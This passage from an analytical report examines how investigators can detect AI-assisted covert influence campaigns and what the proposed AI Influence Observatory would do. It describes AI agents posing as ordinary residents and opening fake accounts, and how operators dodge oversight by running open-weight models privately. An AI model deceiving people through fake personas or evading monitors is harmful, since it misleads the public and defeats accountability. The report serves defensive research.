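AI removes paid workers' reason to take shortcuts, but carelessly designed software could still produce some of the old patterns. No one knows how well a detector trained on those patterns would work against AI-run campaigns.

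### Signals outside the text

Evidence from outside the text is harder to test in an experiment, so the conclusions here come from the cases. Financial records are the clearest example. AI could have improved the careless grant proposals that puzzled Michael Wood, but the foundations' tax filings would still have shown the same payments.

Other changes could hide the money. Governments can close public records, as the US Internal Revenue Service did with some of the foundations' files, and sponsors can pay through intermediaries. AI also makes some payments unnecessary. EBLA paid 16 people in Ghana to run accounts that software could now run. But organizers who want protesters outside a building in Washington still have to find them and perhaps pay them.

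An Internet Research Agency employee used the wrong account to manage "Resisters", a mistake that better writing wouldn't have prevented. More careful staff or software that keeps accounts separate might have prevented it. But software can also create new links, as when a single installation served the French agency's 70 news sites. Platforms can also stop sharing infrastructure data with outsiders.

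An internet outage can reveal where an account is run from by silencing it, however fluent its posts are, although the silence is poor evidence if the account rarely posts. Iran has already weakened this signal by keeping approved users online during blackouts. AI could weaken it further, since a program on a server abroad could keep posting while its operators were cut off.

Insiders can talk about a campaign however convincing its posts are, but a campaign that uses AI may have fewer insiders. A single operator set up the automated system that produced false stories for Bangladesh, whereas Peace Data needed more than twenty writers. Secrecy and fear can also keep people quiet. A campaign that works through a real movement has more trouble avoiding witnesses because it has to deal with the movement's members. They may not know who is behind the campaign, but they can describe who contacted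 them and what that person wanted.

Operator records are the only type of signal that AI has clearly expanded, but the extra records exist only when operators use a model whose company can see their prompts. Olejnik ran everything on ordinary hardware, and none of the 11,520 requests for political replies was refused. The operators' machines may still hold the evidence, as the South Korean agents' machines did, but investigators first need to know whose machines to search.

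## What this means for monitoring

Different institutions hold the signals that survive fluent AI text, and each tends to miss what the others can see.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Logins, devices, past administrators, advertisement purchases | Bank transfers, meetings, activity on other sites |
| AI companies | Prompts, uploaded work reports, instructions to agents | Models on private machines, and often what operators did with the results |
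| Banks and payment firms | Names, amounts and countries | What a payment was really for |
| Prosecutors | Accounts, devices and bank records, with a court's approval | Campaigns that nobody has given them a reason to investigate |
| Journalists and researchers | Public posts on many sites, public records, people willing to talk | Private account data |
| Movements | Who approached them and what that person wanted | Who was behind the approach |

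Banks may have the least evidence, because payments as small as Ionov's to the African People's Socialist Party wouldn't look odd on a statement. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but the law forbids them to tell the customer, so a movement wouldn't learn of its bank's suspicions.

Evidence also fails to reach the people who need it, such as the Florida editor who ran Ervin B. Hoskins's column after OpenAI and Meta had acted against the operation.

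Combining these views can turn weak clues into strong ones. Suppose that one channel in 1,000 belongs to a quiet campaign like the one in *TeleTwin*. The similar-meaning detector is about 4.8 times as likely to flag a campaign channel as a genuine one (80% ÷ 16.6%). Suppose also that a platform's login data and a recruit's testimony each supply a clue that is 50 times as likely for a campaign channel as for a genuine one (an invented figure).

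| Evidence | Probability that the channel belongs to the campaign |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% |
| Similarity flag | 0.5% |
| Similarity flag and login data | 19% |
| Similarity flag, login data and testimony | 92% |

The calculation works only if the clues are independent. If a platform and a newspaper both start from the same list of suspects, their findings count as one clue.

### When operators run their own models

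When an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, an AI company has no prompts to read and no account to ban.

Some operators already work this way. A September 2026 New York Times investigation, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), found that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used Chinese open-weight models to build AI agents that opened fake accounts and posted from them with very little human help. Investigators concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian agents posed as ordinary residents of large American cities, tagged journalists and politicians in comments, and gained nearly 80,000 followers.

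Most of these details come from unnamed officials and researchers, who also called the campaigns crude. But American intelligence agencies and technology companies noticed them, apparently without seeing any prompts, though the article doesn't explain how. One Israeli company's agents created thousands of accounts on four platforms, and a platform can see that kind of activity whichever model is behind it.

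A few weeks later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms of agents were running influence operations at scale. Both accounts can be true if a few hundred crude agents don't count as fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. The Times also described no attempt to recruit anyone.

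Operators' records can leak even when no AI company holds them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But a leak needs an insider, so an operation run by two people on a private computer may never leak.

### Who is still looking

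Journalists used to search public Facebook and Instagram posts with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed which pages had shared a link. Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which shuts out most newsrooms.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that analysed platforms' takedowns, lost most of its staff in the same year and ended its work on elections. It had published more than 70 analyses since 2019, according to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta helped lead that work and has a stake in its reputation, but her examples show why outside analysis was useful.

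In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The Observatory and DFRLab found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had received no likes. The day after Twitter released the data, Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2026 X made an announcement about Chinese accounts that DiResta calls the company's first public takedown in years. This time Darren Linvill had to look for the accounts' posts in an outside archive.

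Republican politicians accused the Observatory of helping the government to censor Americans. DiResta replies that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent its election project 15 tips, that the project thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and that none included a request to remove anything. These figures counter the charge that the department ordered removals, but they don't show how much weight a platform gives to a concern that began with a government.

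The Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, when Congress let its authority lapse, and in April 2025 the State Department shut the smaller office that had replaced it. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August, the director of national intelligence announced that she would close most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center and fold the rest into other units. The Cipher Brief wrote in 2026 that the government had no successor to these bodies. Some capacity must remain, since American intelligence helped investigate the Iranian and Israeli agents, but it is less clear who would now pass on a tip like the one that exposed Peace Data.

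Bondi's order also limited criminal charges under section 951 and the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The trial in the case against Yeshitela's party had already ended by then, but a similar case might not begin today. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) notes that prosecutors have also used sanctions and money-laundering laws, but calls this enforcement "reactive" and "case-by-case".

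Meta still publishes reports on the campaigns it removes. In August 2026 it described operators' experiments with AI as a "technically significant development" and identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns, but gave no details, according to the Times. Meta doesn't publish the list of accounts, so journalists and movements can't check it.

European governments are adding capacity. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) lists new national centres in Poland and Britain and a planned one in Austria. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request private data too. Private data could in principle include some of the infrastructure signals that only platforms hold.

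In practice, researchers get access to platform data slowly. In October 2026 the German research group AlgorithmWatch described how slow regulators and resistant platforms had stalled its requests. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, so the law has some force. But a researcher who waits a year for data can't help a movement decide whether to trust a group that wants to co-host an event next week.

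Some researchers have found ways to work with less data. Linvill and Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, how they tracked 11 false Russian stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. For most of the work, they needed only the number of posts on X, not the posts themselves. They counted how many posts about Zelenskyy mentioned a telltale word such as "yacht" or "Cartier" before and after each story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of the conversation about him on average.

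This is a clever way to avoid needing expensive data, but it only works if the story is already known and contains an unusual word. It couldn't find a persona who spends months befriending one organiser.

### An AI Influence Observatory

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) contains the most detailed plan for rebuilding this capacity. It focuses on the threat from swarms of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their language, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little supervision.

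One proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence and combine technical data with journalism and whistleblowers' reports. An impartial international body would assess claims about serious cross-border incidents and publish what it could verify. Regulators could use its findings.

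The best part of the plan is that it includes whistleblowers and journalists, since human sources supplied more of the known first leads in the sixteen campaigns than any other family of signals. A purely technical observatory would have revealed little about the National Student Association. But the pooled evidence about movements would include evidence about activists. Schroeder and colleagues would limit what members share and let approved researchers analyse it in a protected system, though a movement would still have to trust whoever ran it.

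Their other proposals include:

- detectors that continuously search platforms for unusual coordination, with public audits;
- optional "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that a detector thinks a swarm may have written;
- simulated campaigns for testing detectors;
- stronger proof that an account belongs to a person;
- openly labelled AI agents that answer a campaign once someone has verified it;
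- financial pressure, such as audited figures for bot traffic and no advertising revenue for swarm-made content.

The shields would be risky inside a movement, because each mistaken label on a post would be a small public accusation. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled.

They raise serious objections to identity checks. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people prove they are human and then post anonymously, which would make large persona networks more expensive to run. This proposal would not have helped against Peace Data's freelancers or Yeshitela's party, because those people were who they said they were.

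Governments could also misuse these tools. Schroeder and colleagues call AI agents that respond to campaigns perhaps the most perilous of their proposals, because a government could use them to suppress dissent. The researchers would require independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign. The concern is realistic, since governments that fight covert campaigns also run them. The Stanford Internet Observatory investigated covert accounts run by contractors linked to the Pentagon, and *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported American interest in buying AI for propaganda overseas.

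How much of this is worth doing depends partly on how much harm the campaigns cause. DiResta accepted in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that AI can make foreign campaigns both larger and better, but noted that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

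That uncertainty is a reason to start with measures that take few resources and are easy to reverse, such as sharing tips and giving researchers data. Compulsory identity checks would certainly burden activists, and it is unclear how much they would help.

### Accusing the wrong people

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic trade-off between missed campaigns, which let harm grow, and false positives, which erode trust. Inside a movement, a false positive also gives opponents a reason to ignore the movement, and they may keep using the accusation long after someone has corrected it.

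Hamilton 68 is the best-known example. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project at the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched this online dashboard in August 2017. It displayed the hashtags and links popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance said were connected to Russian influence efforts. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret.

Only some of the accounts belonged to Russian state media or to suspected bots and trolls. The rest belonged to people who, in the Alliance's view, amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not. Journalists regularly called the accounts "Russian bots". In January 2018, when Republicans were using the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to demand the release of a memo about the FBI, two senior Democrats cited the dashboard in asking Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian involvement. A month later Clint Watts, who had helped create Hamilton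 68, told BuzzFeed News, "I'm not convinced on this bot thing."

Twitter's staff had used the dashboard's requests for data to work out which accounts were on the list. In emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023, Yoel Roth, then a member of Twitter's trust and safety team, complained that the list included many legitimate right-leaning users. He wanted to tell them that they had been labelled Russian stooges without evidence. Colleagues urged caution, and Twitter never publicly challenged the list.

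The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as bots or as controlled by Russia, and that it had tried to correct journalists who did. That is fair as far as the journalists are concerned, but someone who simply agreed with a Russian talking point could still be on the list. The list was secret, so nobody on it could object. Twitter had the evidence to correct the mistake but did not release it for five years.

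In 2019 the Alliance replaced the dashboard with Hamilton 2.0, which follows accounts that openly belong to state media and diplomats. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, reports that its American branch took over the dashboard after a merger in January 2026. Listing only official accounts removes the risk of calling a private citizen a Russian agent, but it also means the dashboard can no longer be used to look for covert campaigns. That is probably the right trade-off for a public list.

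In Mexico the accusation came from the government the protesters opposed. A group calling itself Generation Z Mexico announced a march in Mexico City for 15 November 2025. The march attracted much more attention after gunmen killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, on 1 November. Two days before the march, an official at President Claudia Sheinbaum's daily press conference described the online campaign for it as a paid operation costing more than 90 million pesos, about $5 million. He linked the campaign to opposition politicians, a media billionaire and the Atlas Network, an international group of free-market think tanks.

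The organisers said they belonged to no party and spoke for young people tired of violence and corruption. The city government put attendance at about 17,000, and reporters saw people of all ages. Some young influencers had withdrawn their support by then, while former president Vicente Fox and the billionaire Ricardo Salinas Pliego publicly backed the march.

Sheinbaum's government may have been right that opponents paid to promote the march, and some of the march's most powerful supporters backed it openly. But the cost of an online campaign doesn't explain why 17,000 people turned up, and the murder of a mayor was reason enough for many of them. A real protest movement of young people would also produce new accounts and a sudden burst of posts after a shocking event. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine mobilisation often comes in such bursts, which makes it hard to distinguish from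 a coordinated campaign.

A government agency that investigates influence operations will often face this conflict of interest. EU DisinfoLab reports that the head of Poland's new centre, a former deputy minister, has named a far-right politician and a pro-Russian movement as threats to state security. He may be right about both, but an agency that keeps its evidence about foreign operators separate from its views on domestic politicians will find it easier to persuade those politicians' supporters.

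### Acting on a suspicion

An investigator can open an inquiry because of a similarity score but should never decide the outcome by one. Two activists may score high only because they read the same newsletter, and a low score doesn't clear an account either, since the MEK's accounts showed no visible coordination. A finding against someone requires a link to an operator that doesn't depend on the person's opinions, such as a shared login, a payment, a work report or a witness. Writing down the most likely innocent explanation and checking it first also helps.

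Anyone running a detector should measure its mistakes separately for each political community, since *TeleTwin*'s detectors wrongly flagged some communities far more often than others. They can do this by running the detector on accounts known to be genuine and counting how many it flags.

A small sample can make a detector look more accurate in such an audit than it is. If the detector flags none of 300 genuine accounts, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level (roughly 3 ÷ 300). In a movement with 50,000 accounts, that would mean wrongly flagging 500 people. If it flags none of eight accounts, the true rate could be as high as 31%. An auditor should therefore publish the sample size next to the error rate.

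When an operator has helped to organise a real event, the platform should remove the operator and leave the event with its real hosts, which Facebook did not do in Washington in 2018. This means transferring control to a co-host and keeping the guest list and the hosts' own posts. If an event has no genuine host, closing it makes sense as long as the platform tells the people who planned to attend.

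Platforms and AI companies should also tell those affected, preferably before they tell the press, including co-hosts, recruits, editors who received articles, and people or organisations whose identities an operator copied. They should name the account involved, say what they know and don't know, and explain how to dispute the finding. They should use a channel that the recipient can verify, because some of the Washington organisers mistook Facebook's emails for phishing.

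Direct contact isn't always safe. A message from an American AI company could endanger someone in Iran whose details were in the MEK's files, so the company may need advice from a group that knows the local risks. If police are still investigating, the notice may have to wait, but the company should set a date to review the delay.

A company with a stake in the dispute, as OpenAI has in data centres, should publish enough detail for others to check its findings, such as the hashtag that led Linvill to the matching posts on X.

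### Checks a movement can make

A movement can protect itself by checking the few people who will control its money, accounts, events or contact lists, without investigating its wider membership. It can ask everyone it checks the same questions, whatever their politics or nationality.

- **Funders.** Ask in writing where the money originally comes from and whether anyone else has a say in how the group spends it. Keep a record of what the funder asks for later, since Ionov's requests revealed more than his payments did. Publish larger gifts.
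- **Administrators.** Make sure that at least two people whom the group knows offline control every page and event. Give newcomers limited permissions at first and review the list regularly. Someone with a good reason to stay anonymous can meet one trusted organiser, who doesn't need to keep a copy of any document.
- **New partners.** Ask established local groups whether they have worked with them. Call on a number from an independent source, and find out who will attend the event in person.
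- **Contact details.** Don't give attendees' names or phone numbers to a sponsor. Black Fist's "Taylor" asked a self-defence trainer for exactly that.

If someone fails a check, the group has reason to refuse the money or deny them administrator access. But a failed check doesn't prove that the person works for a foreign government, and the group shouldn't announce it as if it did. Two organisers can keep a short note of what happened and pass it to a platform or a journalist if the same person approaches other groups.

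Searching members' posts for suspicious opinions would harm the movement. In the 1960s, under its COINTELPRO programme, the FBI spread false rumours that particular activists were informers because it knew how much damage such suspicion could do. An operator who can't take over a movement might be content to see its members investigate one another.

These checks also have little value if leaders already know who the sponsor is, as some National Student Association leaders did. Ordinary members then need published accounts that show where the money comes from, and someone outside the leadership who is willing to read them.
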